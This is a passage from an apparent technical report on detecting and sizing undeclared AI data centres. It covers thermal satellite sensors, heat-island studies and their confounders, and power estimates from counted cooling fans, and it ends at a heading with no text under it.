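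In a rough calculation, radiation accounts for less than half a per cent of the heat leaving a data centre's cooling surface. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a 500-square-metre surface at 42 °C, in surroundings at 27 °C, emits about 99 watts more per square metre than the surroundings do, or 50 kW in all. If air passes through the same area at 2 metres a second and leaves 11 °C warmer, it carries away about 13 MW.

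Evaporative cooling is even harder to detect with a thermal camera. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules without raising its temperature. A cooling tower could remove 40 MW of heat by evaporating about 17 litres a second, or 1,400 tonnes a day. On a dry day it can cool water to below the outside air temperature, and its outer surfaces may be within a few degrees of those nearby. In cold weather the vapour condenses into a visible plume, but the droplets soon cool to about the temperature of the air.

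Koopmanschap and Barten expect a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which gives off about 10 MW of heat, to use arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. An inspector would be looking for sites of about this size, and their cooling equipment is distinctive even where it is not very warm. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe how the signature weakens as a facility shrinks towards 100 H100-equivalents.

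### Five sensors

Satellites that measure surface temperature were mostly built for weather, farming and climate research. MODIS, on two NASA satellites, and its successor VIIRS cover the whole Earth every day in coarse detail. Landsat, which NASA runs with the US Geological Survey, takes more detailed images but less often. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, measures how plants use water. HotSat is a series of commercial satellites from the British company SatVu. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists the properties of the first one in *About HotSat-1*.

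The table gives design figures. Its last column shows how much the 500 square metres of cooling surface would warm one pixel.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Wavelengths (micrometres) | Time between passes | Smallest detectable difference | Signal from 500 m² at +15 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 1 km | 11 and 12 | About 12 hours per satellite | 0.05 °C | 0.0075 °C |
| VIIRS | 750 m | 11 and 12 | About 12 hours per satellite | 0.07 °C | 0.013 °C |
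| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 11 and 12 | 16 days each, 8 together | 0.4 °C | 0.75 °C |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 8 to 12.5 | A few days, at varying hours | 0.3 °C | 1.5 °C |
| HotSat-1 | 3.5 to 6.8 m | 3.7 to 5 at night, 4.5 to 5 by day | 1 to 2 days | Under 2 °C | 15 °C |

HotSat works at shorter wavelengths than the others. A telescope's blur grows in proportion to wavelength, which is why WISE's images were twice as blurred at 22 micrometres as at 12. A small satellite can therefore take sharper pictures near 4 micrometres than near 11, but sunlight is still fairly strong at 4 micrometres, and some of it reflects off roofs. During the day, HotSat-1 used a filter that blocked the part of its range with the most reflected sunlight.

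### A small warm surface in a large pixel

The last column of the table follows from a simple formula. If a surface of area A is warmer than its surroundings by ΔT and lies inside a pixel of width p, the pixel as a whole appears warmer by about

ΔT × A / p².

A 100-metre pixel covers 10,000 square metres, of which the cooling surface fills 5%, and 5% of 15 °C is 0.75 °C. A 1-kilometre pixel covers a million square metres, so the surface fills 0.05% of it and adds 0.0075 °C. A 3.5-metre pixel covers only 12 square metres. The same surface would fill about 40 such pixels, each showing the full 15 °C. (Brightness is not exactly proportional to temperature, but for a difference of 15 °C the error is small.)

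HotSat-1 is the least sensitive instrument in the table but still the best for this purpose. Its signal would be more than seven times the smallest difference it can detect. The ratio is about two for Landsat and about one seventh for MODIS. To reach even the noise level of MODIS, a site would need 3,300 square metres of such cooling surface. At the rate worked out above, that corresponds to almost 90 MW, while the example run of 10^26 FLOP needs 30 to 45 MW.

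Differences between surfaces are a larger problem than instrument noise. On a sunny morning a dark roof can be more than 10 °C warmer than the lawn beside it, and a pixel 0.75 °C warmer than its neighbour is ordinary. Bare metal looks cooler than it is because it emits less thermal radiation than concrete or paint at the same temperature. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of how building materials warm a city, puts the accuracy of Landsat's temperatures at about 3 °C. Much of that error shifts neighbouring pixels together, so comparisons within an image are more accurate than that, but materials that emit differently can still produce a false temperature difference.

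### Twenty-five years of images of one building

The Pando investigation is a good test of what Landsat can do because the site is small. The data centre has a capacity of 12 MW, and one of its four server rooms was empty when the reporters visited. The reporters used 32,861 temperature readings from 25 years of images, and compared 2000 to 2013, before the data centre existed, with 2017 to 2025, when it was running. Their controls were a nearby post office depot and a nearby textile warehouse, neither of which has industrial cooling.

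After the data centre opened, its site was 2.1 °C warmer than the surrounding area. About 0.2 °C of this was a background trend. Using a statistical model, the reporters attributed most of the rest to the replacement of vegetation with a building, a car park and paving, which left only 0.32 °C for the servers and their cooling. Critics say a better-known 2026 study of data-centre heat islands failed to separate the effect of the changed land surface from the heat of the servers and cooling.

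The temperature stayed nearly level for the first 150 metres around the data centre, whereas it fell steadily with distance from the walls of the two warehouses. The reporters attribute the difference to exhaust air that spreads and warms the ground around the data centre.

A real effect of about this size is plausible, and it is close to what the dilution formula predicts for a small site. The reported odds of less than one in a billion that it arose by chance are harder to accept, because neighbouring pixels in the same image are not independent readings. The building and the servers also both arrived between the two periods, so the 0.32 °C depends on how well the model corrects for the building. The level stretch of 150 metres is only one and a half of Landsat's thermal pixels wide, and resampling the images to 30 metres added little real detail.

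Even if the result is correct, it depended on knowing the site's address and opening date and having decades of images. Without these, a searcher would have seen only a site 2 °C warmer than its surroundings, which is also true of many new warehouses.

### The Rockdale image

At a resolution of 3.5 metres, single pieces of equipment become visible. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, a data centre whose machines only repeat one kind of calculation to earn cryptocurrency. According to the company, the image shows separate heat signatures for the chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site are active or dormant.

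SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that Rockdale is home to a 700 MW mine owned by Riot Platforms, the largest in the United States. That is more than fifteen times the power of the example training run. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that the image came from HotSat-1, which worked only from June to December 2023. SatVu had no working satellite when it described the image as showing "near-real-time activity".

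The image is good evidence that a satellite can tell a warm transformer from a cold one at a very large site. SatVu published it without temperatures or an operator's log, so outsiders cannot check how often "dormant" equipment was really off, or whether a unit's brightness is related to its load. The camera records only the outside of the structure. A SatVu executive told Payload that thermal images let one see "what is happening underneath the structure", but that has to be inferred from which coolers and transformers are warm.

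The image doesn't show what the machines are computing, because AI chips drawing the same power would warm the coolers just as much. SatVu itself calls the mine a data centre and presents it to customers interested in AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) went further and told investors that the company's images can reveal when a new data centre starts work, often days or weeks before any announcement. This is a sales document, and its only example is the Rockdale image, which captures a single moment and so doesn't show a start-up. The claim is reasonable in principle, because if cooling equipment turns warm after months of being cold, it is hard to explain except by the data centre starting work.

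### The newer HotSat satellites

HotSat-2 went into orbit on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents its first published images, which show two oil refineries and a gas plant. One of the refineries, in Santiago de Cuba, was warm on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced that it was producing fuel from domestic crude. An inspector would want this kind of evidence from a country where outsiders have little access. But a data centre would be harder to detect, because its coolers are perhaps 15 °C warmer than the air, while a refinery's furnaces run at hundreds of degrees.

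SatVu also says that the gas plant, Gorgon in Western Australia, was running at half capacity, but does not explain how it derived that figure from the image. The company began commercial service at the end of June. *SatVu's HotSat-2 Commercial Operations Begin* (Martin, 2026), written for one of SatVu's investors, reports that the company's announcement of the service added a synthetic-fuel plant in South Africa and the roads of Riyadh at night. None of the five places in the two announcements is a data centre. HotSat-3 has since joined HotSat-2, and *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (SatNews, 2026) reported its first images in December 2026.

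### Places that stay warm at night

Scher and Thiergart describe a test that looks for places whose temperature hardly changes over the day. Data centres run around the clock, so their temperature may stay within a narrow range, while ordinary buildings warm and cool with the sun and with working hours.

A satellite measures the outside of a data centre, where temperatures vary even though the server rooms stay at a steady temperature. The coolers stay roughly a fixed amount above the air temperature, so they warm and cool with the air. If the air is 30 °C at midday and 15 °C at midnight, and the coolers are always 15 °C warmer, they would be at 45 °C and 30 °C. A dark roof next to them might reach 50 °C in the sun and fall to 10 °C at night, since a roof under a clear sky radiates its heat away and can become colder than the air. In this example, the coolers change by 15 °C, compared with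 40 °C for the roof.

The working coolers in this example are 5 °C cooler than the roof at midday but 20 °C warmer at midnight. A better version of the test therefore looks for a spot that is warmer than its surroundings every night, whatever its temperature by day. Resolution limits this version too. If the coolers fill 5% of a 100-metre pixel and the roof fills the rest, the pixel's daily temperature change shrinks from 40 °C to 38.75 °C, and at midnight the pixel is 1 °C warmer than the roof alone. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, an inspector could track the temperature of the coolers themselves.

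The satellites pass at different hours. MODIS, on the satellite Terra, crosses at about 10:30 in the morning and at night (*Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning*, 2025), but its pixels are too large. Landsat takes most of its images in the morning. ECOSTRESS passes at a different hour each time, so over several weeks it can build up a full daily curve at 70-metre resolution. HotSat-2 may be the best placed. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Satellite: HOTSAT-2*, lists an orbit that crosses the equator at noon, and so also at midnight, close to the two extremes of the example.

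Nobody seems to have published a trial of this test on known data centres. A trial would be cheap because it could use existing images. It would also need to compare data centres with the many other places that run all night, such as cold stores and hospitals.

### A known address and a whole country

Existing satellites are quite useful if an inspector already suspects a site. HotSat-1 could return to the same place every day or two, so a satellite like it would have 50 to 100 chances to photograph a site during a 100-day training run. Landsat 8 and 9 together would have about 12. Cloud would spoil many of these chances, because infrared at these wavelengths does not pass through thick cloud, although SatVu's advice to investors promises oversight "regardless of weather". Even 20 clear images would show whether a site that its owner has declared closed is still warm, or whether a new building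 has begun to draw power.

Searching a whole country for an unknown site would take one satellite months or years. A HotSat-1 scene covered 16 square kilometres, and the satellite could take 200 scenes a day, for a total of 3,200 square kilometres. At that rate, it would need about 170 days to photograph a country the size of France once, and more than eight years for China. These figures assume no cloud and no other customers. The night test needs repeated images, preferably by day as well, which multiplies the time.

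More satellites would help. The WMO lists HotSat-2 as part of a planned group of seven, and seven satellites with HotSat-1's capacity could cover France in under a month and China in 14 months. SatVu has told Payload that it eventually wants to offer 20 passes a day, which is how often the group could return to one place, not how often it could photograph the whole Earth.

Coarser satellites are of limited use for finding candidate sites to examine more closely. MODIS and VIIRS cover the whole Earth daily, but the example site is too faint for them. A gigawatt site with proportionally more cooling surface would warm a MODIS pixel by more than half a degree, but a construction project that large would be noticeable without thermal images. Landsat covers the land every eight days and could in principle detect a 10 MW site, but a great many roofs would also show up as candidates.

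The candidate sites would have to come from other sources, such as ordinary photographs, electricity records or informants. If these narrowed the search to 2% of China, one HotSat could photograph that area in 60 days. Aircraft and drones could then provide a closer view. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these offer centimetre resolution and side views, which settle some cases that satellite images leave open, but they must fly either with the country's permission or in secret.

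Published infrared images support the claim that satellites can check sites someone has already picked out. Wasil and colleagues go further and call infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centres. Their own precedent is a case of checking, since the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to test what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends infrared images chiefly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. As Wasil and colleagues suggest, an agreement could make such checks easier if its members promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and Russia did in their nuclear arms treaties.

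## What else looks like heat from a data centre?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the land around data centres grew about 2 °C warmer after they opened, but most of that rise probably has causes other than the servers. The study used MODIS, a satellite instrument whose pixels are so large that the cooling equipment of a 40 MW site should warm one by only about 0.02 °C, a hundredth of the reported rise. If servers caused the full rise, an inspector could search whole countries for data centres with free daily MODIS images. Because they probably cause little of it, such a search would mainly find new buildings.

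### The heat-island study

The team used land surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid. They removed seasonal swings, averaged the readings by month, and compared each site before and after its data centre began operating. The temperature rose by 2.07 °C on average and by 9.1 °C in the most extreme case. The rise shrank with distance but was still about 1 °C at 4.5 kilometres, and the team estimated that it extended to 10 kilometres.

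*Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026) puts the paper's sample at 8,472 data centres outside urban areas, while *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives more than 6,000. The paper calls them AI hyperscalers, a term for the very large sites of the biggest computing companies. But Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body, says most are smaller sites of around 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom.

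Marinoni and colleagues assume that heat from the servers causes the warming, and most of the remedies they propose would cut electricity use. Andy Masley, a writer who often disputes claims about AI's environmental harm, objected within days that the researchers had simply measured the heat of new roofs and car parks. Plants keep a field cool by evaporating water, and construction removes them. Masley says buildings and paving can be 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day.

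The dilution formula gives the area of new, warmer surfaces needed to raise a large pixel's average temperature by a given amount. A 500-metre pixel covers 250,000 square metres. If the new surfaces are 20 °C hotter than the grass they replace, covering a tenth of the pixel (25,000 square metres) would raise its average by 2 °C. A 9 °C rise would take 112,500 square metres, which is still smaller than many large data-centre campuses.

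### How much could the servers warm the ground?

Masley also estimated the servers' contribution directly. He took a data centre of 100 MW, far larger than most in the study, and a circle around it with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, where the paper shows a rise of about 1.5 °C. The circle covers about 8 million square metres. If all the heat somehow went into the ground inside it, each square metre would receive

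100,000,000 W ÷ 8,000,000 m² = 12.5 W/m².

In a light breeze, a surface loses at least 10 to 15 more watts per square metre for each degree it is warmed. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer would therefore take at least 15 W/m², more than the data centre could supply even in this impossible case.

In reality, most of the warm air rises or blows away. Masley assumes that 2% to 5% of the heat, or 0.25 to 0.625 W/m², reaches the ground. He divides this by a heat-loss rate of 12.5 W/m² per °C, the middle of the range (its match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), and gets a warming of 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

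The 2% to 5% figure is a guess, but even if 20% of the heat reached the ground, the warming would be only 0.2 °C. The estimate also leaves out the coolers, whose warm surfaces the satellite measures directly. At 100 MW, the coolers would add about 0.06 °C to the one-kilometre pixel that contains them, and nothing to the land several kilometres away.

### The reply and the unexplained step

Marinoni and colleagues do not seem to have answered the objection about roofs and paving directly. The closest they come is in the original press coverage. According to Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C*, which reposts a New Scientist report, they chose sites away from densely populated areas because other factors can affect surface temperature. Marinoni also said that nothing else could explain the warming of whole regions.

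Choosing rural sites keeps old cities out of the sample, but it strengthens the objection, because a rural data centre is more likely to have replaced a field. The regional examples are also weak. One is the Bajío in Mexico, which according to Masley received $37.6 billion of foreign investment between 2004 and 2019, nearly two thirds of it for manufacturing. Data centres were a small part of what companies built there.

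The timing of the rise is harder to explain. In the paper's graph, the average temperature jumps when the data centres open and is flat again within about a month. Construction takes much longer than a month, so new surfaces should have started warming the pixel well before the data centres opened. Masley first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks last. He withdrew the part about roofs after people who knew more about construction told him that a finished roof is often cooler than a building site, and he now calls the graph a mystery.

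Heat from servers does not explain the jump either. Operators fill a data centre over months or years, so its heat should build up gradually. Large sites should also warm the land much more than small ones, so the results should vary widely between sites, but Masley points out that the error bars are narrow. He suspects that the opening dates are unreliable, but random errors in the dates would turn a sharp step into a slope. Date errors could produce a step only if the database often listed the end of construction as the opening. A step this clean across thousands of different projects may come from how the team processed the data. The database of sites is not public, so outsiders cannot check.

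### A test near Tokyo

*New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a later study that compared 12 data centres near Tokyo with control sites. A team led by Jiawei Jing used 13 years of thermal satellite images to follow the data centres, which were built between 2011 and 2025. After a data centre opened, the ground was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the cropland or open field before it. At night, when server heat should be easiest to notice, the change directly over the sites was negligible. Across the whole cluster, several kilometres wide, the night-time warming was under 0.3 °C.

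At sites in dry and continental climates, the team also found that night-time warming began during construction, before anyone had installed servers. They calculated that the large regional temperature rises in the earlier study would require 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres can release.

These results are strong evidence against servers as the cause of the 2 °C, but they also complicate Masley's account. A new roof can either warm or cool a site by day, depending on its colour and what it replaced. Twelve sites near one city cannot show which effect is more common worldwide. For an inspector, daytime warming is a poor sign of a data centre, since the temperature can change in either direction.

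Harper reports that concentrated vents at a data centre in a dry climate can warm the air within a few hundred metres by less than 1 °C, which fits the averages that the Arizona State University team measured from cars.

### Controls that would settle it

Researchers could settle the dispute by pairing each data centre with a warehouse of similar size and roof colour, built at about the same time on similar land nearby. The effect of the servers and their cooling would then be

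(change at the data centre) − (change at the warehouse).

The subtraction removes the regional trend, the weather and most of the building's effect. For example, if the data centre site warmed by 2.1 °C and the warehouse site by 1.8 °C, the servers would account for the 0.3 °C difference. In Futurism's *Hot Commodity*, Chris Preist of the University of Bristol also says he wants follow-up research to separate the heat of computation from that of the building.

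The researchers would need separate dates for when the land was cleared, the roof was finished and the site first used power. Electricity records would help even more, because warming caused by servers should rise and fall with their load. Some of the best comparisons would be finished data centres still waiting for a grid connection, because they have the roof and the car park but no heat from computing.

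Land-cover change mainly creates false alarms for a monitor. Ordinary satellite photographs can show that a building has replaced a field, but not whether the building contains servers. Comparing the site with warehouses can show whether it is unusually warm for a building of its kind.

### Sun, surfaces and weather

Sunlight causes false alarms at night as well as by day, because concrete and asphalt store heat. *NASA Data Shows Fierce Surface Temperatures During Phoenix Heat Wave*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that built surfaces in Phoenix did not cool fully overnight in July 2023. The hottest surface that the VIIRS sensor measured in the city was at the airport.

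Two images from the same night can separate stored sunlight from machine heat, because a car park loses its stored heat by dawn while a busy data centre's coolers stay warm. The best time to look is the hour before dawn. Images taken at midnight, such as HotSat-2's, show more of the day's leftover heat.

Different materials can also create a temperature difference that does not exist. A thermal sensor measures radiation, and software converts the reading to a temperature using an assumed emissivity, the fraction of the maximum possible thermal radiation that a surface emits. If the assumed value is wrong by a small fraction e, the temperature is wrong by roughly

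λT²e / 14,388,

where λ is the wavelength in micrometres and T the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K and 11 micrometres, a 1% error in emissivity shifts the result by about 0.7 °C. That is nearly the whole signal that 500 square metres of coolers would produce in a Landsat pixel. At 4 micrometres, near HotSat's range, the same error causes a shift of only 0.25 °C.

Bare metal is the extreme case, since it emits little and reflects the cold sky. A steel housing at 42 °C with an emissivity of 0.3, under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −43 °C, would read about −9 °C at 11 micrometres if the software treated it as a perfect emitter. Low emissivity can therefore hide real equipment, and a painted roof can cause a false alarm because it looks warmer than a metal roof beside it.

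An inspector can cancel much of this error by comparing readings of the same spot over time, because its emissivity changes little unless someone repaints it or it gets wet. ECOSTRESS also measures at several thermal wavelengths, so its software can estimate temperature and emissivity together.

Cloud mostly hides sites. *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026), a study of how to fill gaps in thermal images, began with 60 daytime Landsat scenes of the New York area taken in 2022. Eight had usable readings for less than 10% of the area. The other 52 were not all clear, since a scene that was 85% cloud would still have met the 10% threshold.

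Cloud can cause false alarms too. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026), a dataset for research on heat in cities, explains that a cloudy pixel shows a lower temperature than the surface beneath it. If the software misses a thin cloud, the clear ground beside it looks unusually warm. Repeat images solve this because clouds move between them.

Filling the gaps with a model is riskier. The New York study estimates missing temperatures from a coarse weather dataset and a yearly description of each patch of land. That may be good enough to map a city's heat, but it cannot reveal that a data centre started running last week under cloud. Such a model could be more useful as a control, predicting how warm an ordinary building should be on a clear night. An inspector could then look for places that stay warmer than predicted.

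Wind usually makes a real site harder to detect. If a stronger wind doubles the rate at which a surface loses heat for each degree it is above air temperature, the same heat supply keeps the surface only half as many degrees warmer than the air. Wind also cools sun-heated roofs, so both they and real sites show up most clearly in images taken on calm nights.

Wind can help someone with thermometers on the ground tell a data centre from a car park, because the data centre's plume of warm air shifts with the wind direction while the car park's warmth stays put. In Hoodline's *Phoenix Data Centers Turn Desert Blocks Into Digital Hot Zones* (2026), David Sailor, who leads the Arizona research, says his team found the plume whatever the wind direction. In one run, the area closest to a data centre was about 1.4 °C warmer than a zone slightly farther away.

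Sailor also says that concentrated sites can give off thousands of watts per square metre, more than the noon sun delivers. This does not contradict Masley's 12.5 W/m², which is the heat of a 100 MW data centre averaged over 8 square kilometres. Averaged over a 5-hectare site, the same heat is 2,000 W/m².

The background temperature changes with the seasons. A growing crop keeps a field cool, so a building next to it stands out in summer. After the harvest, the bare soil warms and the contrast shrinks. An analyst who compares June with September could mistake farming for a change in a data centre's activity. Comparing the same month in different years avoids most of this problem if the crop is the same.

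### Furnaces and cold stores

Heavy industry gives off a lot of heat, but much of it comes from surfaces far hotter than a data centre's coolers. Steelworks handle molten metal at around 1,550 °C, the outer surface of a cement kiln is at perhaps 300 °C, and refineries have furnaces and burn off unwanted gas in open flames. Hotter objects emit a larger share of their radiation at shorter wavelengths, so a satellite that measures at both 4 and 11 micrometres can recognise them.

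The table compares each surface with ground at 27 °C, assuming all of them emit perfectly and ignoring reflected sunlight. The last column divides the increase at 4 micrometres by the increase at 11.

| Surface | Temperature | Brightness at 4 µm | Brightness at 11 µm | Ratio of increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler at a data centre or cold store | 42 °C | 1.8 times the ground | 1.2 times | 3 |
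| Dark roof in strong sun | 60 °C | 3.3 times | 1.6 times | 4 |
| Shell of a cement kiln | 300 °C | 300 times | 9 times | 39 |
| Molten steel | 1,550 °C | 26,000 times | 74 times | 360 |

The ratio works even in a large pixel. If a hot surface fills only 1% of the pixel, both increases shrink to a hundredth and their ratio stays the same. MODIS and VIIRS carry both kinds of channel, and their fire-detection software relies on this contrast. Monitors could therefore use existing daily data to remove many furnaces from a list of suspected sites. The ratio cannot distinguish a cooler from a sunlit roof, so monitors still need night images.

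Furnaces can also hide a data centre, because their heat can dominate a coarse pixel and mask the much weaker signal of a computing site nearby. Finding a furnace at a hot site therefore does not rule out a data centre there. Sharp images that show separate pieces of equipment would help, as would comparing the steelworks' energy use with its output.

Cold stores are harder to tell apart from data centres because they use the same sort of cooling equipment. Their refrigeration plants reject heat through condensers or cooling towers, day and night, at similar temperatures. Size distinguishes some of them. A very large cold store of half a million cubic metres would draw about 2.3 MW on average if it used 40 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre a year, far less than the 30 to 45 MW of the example training run.

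But the condensers release more heat than the plant draws in electricity, because they also release the heat it pumps out of the cold rooms. If nearly all the power goes to refrigeration, and each unit of electricity removes two units of heat, the condensers release three units of heat. The 2.3 MW cold store would then give off about 7 MW from its cooling equipment, close to the output of a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Large cold stores would therefore be false alarms in a search for data centres of that size.

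An electricity meter would distinguish a data centre from a cold store, because a data centre's coolers release about as much heat as the site draws in power, while a cold store's condensers release two or three times its power draw. A cold store also releases more heat in summer, when more heat leaks in and has to be removed, while servers release about the same heat all year if their workload is steady. A cold store's loading docks and refrigerated lorries are also easy to recognise in photographs. Other industries with constant electricity demand are easier to mistake for data centres in power records than in thermal images.

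### Cooling design, partial load and reused heat

Two data centres that draw the same power can look quite different in a thermal image. Dry coolers are easier to detect than evaporative towers, and a simple formula shows what affects their signal. A dry cooler of area A that is ΔT warmer than the air removes heat at a rate

Q = U × A × ΔT,

where U depends mainly on the design of the coils and the speed of the air. By the dilution formula, the cooler warms a pixel of width p by A × ΔT / p², which equals Q / (U × p²). For a coarse satellite, then, it makes little difference whether the operator uses a small hot cooler or a large mild one. A sharp image would show the small one as a brighter spot.

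*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) describes how AI is speeding up data centres' move from air to liquid cooling. Liquid carries heat away from a chip more effectively than air, so the water that leaves the building can be warmer and often needs no refrigeration. Newer sites may therefore have fewer chillers and hotter dry coolers than inspectors would expect from older ones.

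Some dry coolers spray water on their coils only in hot weather. A site that uses them could look warm on a mild night and much fainter during a heat wave, even though its servers are equally busy. A single image could miss it, so a monitor would need images from different seasons and the air temperature when each was taken.

Partial load also hides real sites. A data centre built for 40 MW might use 10 MW in its first months, and a satellite would then record about a quarter of the heat you would expect from its equipment. Repeated sharp images could show more coolers warming as the operator installs servers. This gradual rise is useful evidence because a new roof or car park changes a site's temperature only once. A warehouse slowly filling with goods would not warm this way either, but a cold store or factory that expands in stages might.

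Some operators sell or give away their heat. Judge reports that mayors from 41 cities launched a pact in June 2026 that covers the storage and reuse of waste heat, so the practice may spread. If a data centre supplies a district heating network, much of its heat escapes in winter from thousands of homes instead of from one set of coolers. In summer the homes need little heating, so the coolers take over again and images taken then would reveal most of the hidden output. The network's records could account for the rest.

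*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* also cites work on using waste heat for desalination and for generating electricity. Generating electricity can remove only a small part of the heat signal. An engine running between water at 60 °C and air at 20 °C can turn at most 12% of the heat into electricity (the thermodynamic limit, 1 − 293/333), and real engines achieve less, so at least 88% still has to leave the site as heat.

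Heat released into the sea is hard to distinguish from natural temperature variation, which Teague and colleagues put at 0.3 to 0.5 °C either way even in the steadier ocean basins.

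## Can cooling equipment and exhaust gas reveal power draw?

Ordinary photographs avoid most of these confounders because they show the cooling equipment rather than its temperature. An analyst who can count the coolers and knows how much heat each type removes can estimate how much power a site could use, whatever the weather that day. If the site burns gas to make its own electricity, some satellites can measure the pollution in its exhaust, which gives another clue to its power use.

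### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI starts from high-resolution satellite and aerial images. Cooling units usually appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators form a row along the side, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. In the United States, a substation, which converts high-voltage power from the grid, looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, it is often inside a building, so only the cables are visible.

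Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, and suggest that cooling may be the key difference. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government survey figures that support this. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside a building that small is unusual. But the US has millions of commercial buildings, and 3% of them is still well over 100,000, so an analyst has to look at the size of the cooling plant as well as its presence.

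To estimate that size, the analyst identifies the type of cooler and counts its fans, which takes images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of a unit predict fairly well how much heat it can remove. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity of one unit × number of units / cooling overhead

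total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the coolers also remove from lighting and power supplies. Their total capacity should therefore lie between the IT power and the power of the whole facility. If a site has 44 MW of cooling and an overhead of 1.1, its IT power is 40 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole facility can draw 48 MW.

### Seven towers in Omaha

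One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document provides a check, because it lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute count as one "cooling tower ton", which equals 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

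144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is impressive for a count of fans in a photograph, but they describe how much heat the towers can remove, not how much power the building uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a timeline of the site, estimates the IT power of each building at 79 MW. The cooling overhead cannot exceed the peak PUE, which Epoch AI normally takes to be 1.2 for Google. At 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power, more than twice the estimate.

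The reason for the gap is unclear, though operators often install spare coolers and size them for the hottest days, which could explain part of it. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings for its Omaha timeline, but an inspector would not have these for an undeclared site. An inspector with only the photograph might have estimated this building's computing capacity at twice its real value.

Even a correct figure for capacity does not show how much power a site is using. A photograph cannot show whether the fans are turning or how fast. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, describes a 50 MW building on the Vineland campus. Its reported start date was October 2025, and by March 2026 its rooftop cooling was fully installed, but thermal images indicated that it was not operating.

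Without thermal images, analysts have to infer when a building starts operating from the state of its construction. Epoch AI dates the start of operations at the first Omaha building to 8 April 2024 because its roof had been finished for six months and the equipment around it had looked complete for five. For the third building it gives 30 June 2026, since little construction remained in mid-May. These are sensible guesses, but a site waiting for chips or a grid connection would look the same.

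### How far the estimates miss

According to the manufacturers' specifications, a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors found so far are smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

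The model is a little less accurate than those percentages suggest, because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the reference data after finding larger errors at first. A further analysis suggests that any given estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 40 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 29 and 56 MW.

Other documents narrow the range considerably. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six sources for total power, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. These give figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits are often useful because they list the number and capacity of the backup generators, though at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly cover only part of the load. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier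 Data Centers Hub* is right that combining images, permits and hardware specifications can estimate capacity within "surprisingly narrow margins", but for an undeclared site, only the images might be available.

Mistaking one kind of cooler for another causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and estimated the power draw at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. It later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers.

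Air-cooled units and cooling towers look similar from above, but a tower removes much more heat per fan because the air leaving it carries water vapour. A 5.5-metre fan blowing air at 10 metres a second moves about 240 cubic metres a second. If that air warms by 11 °C but gains no water vapour, it carries away about 3 MW. The model's estimate for a tower fan of that size in Omaha is 15 MW. Epoch AI noticed the Fairwater mistake because the result was absurd, but it could easily have missed an error that only doubled the figure.

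The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. For now, Epoch AI can recognise these buildings by their shape because it has seen others like them, but it has to estimate their power draw from other evidence.

### Most discoveries start with the news

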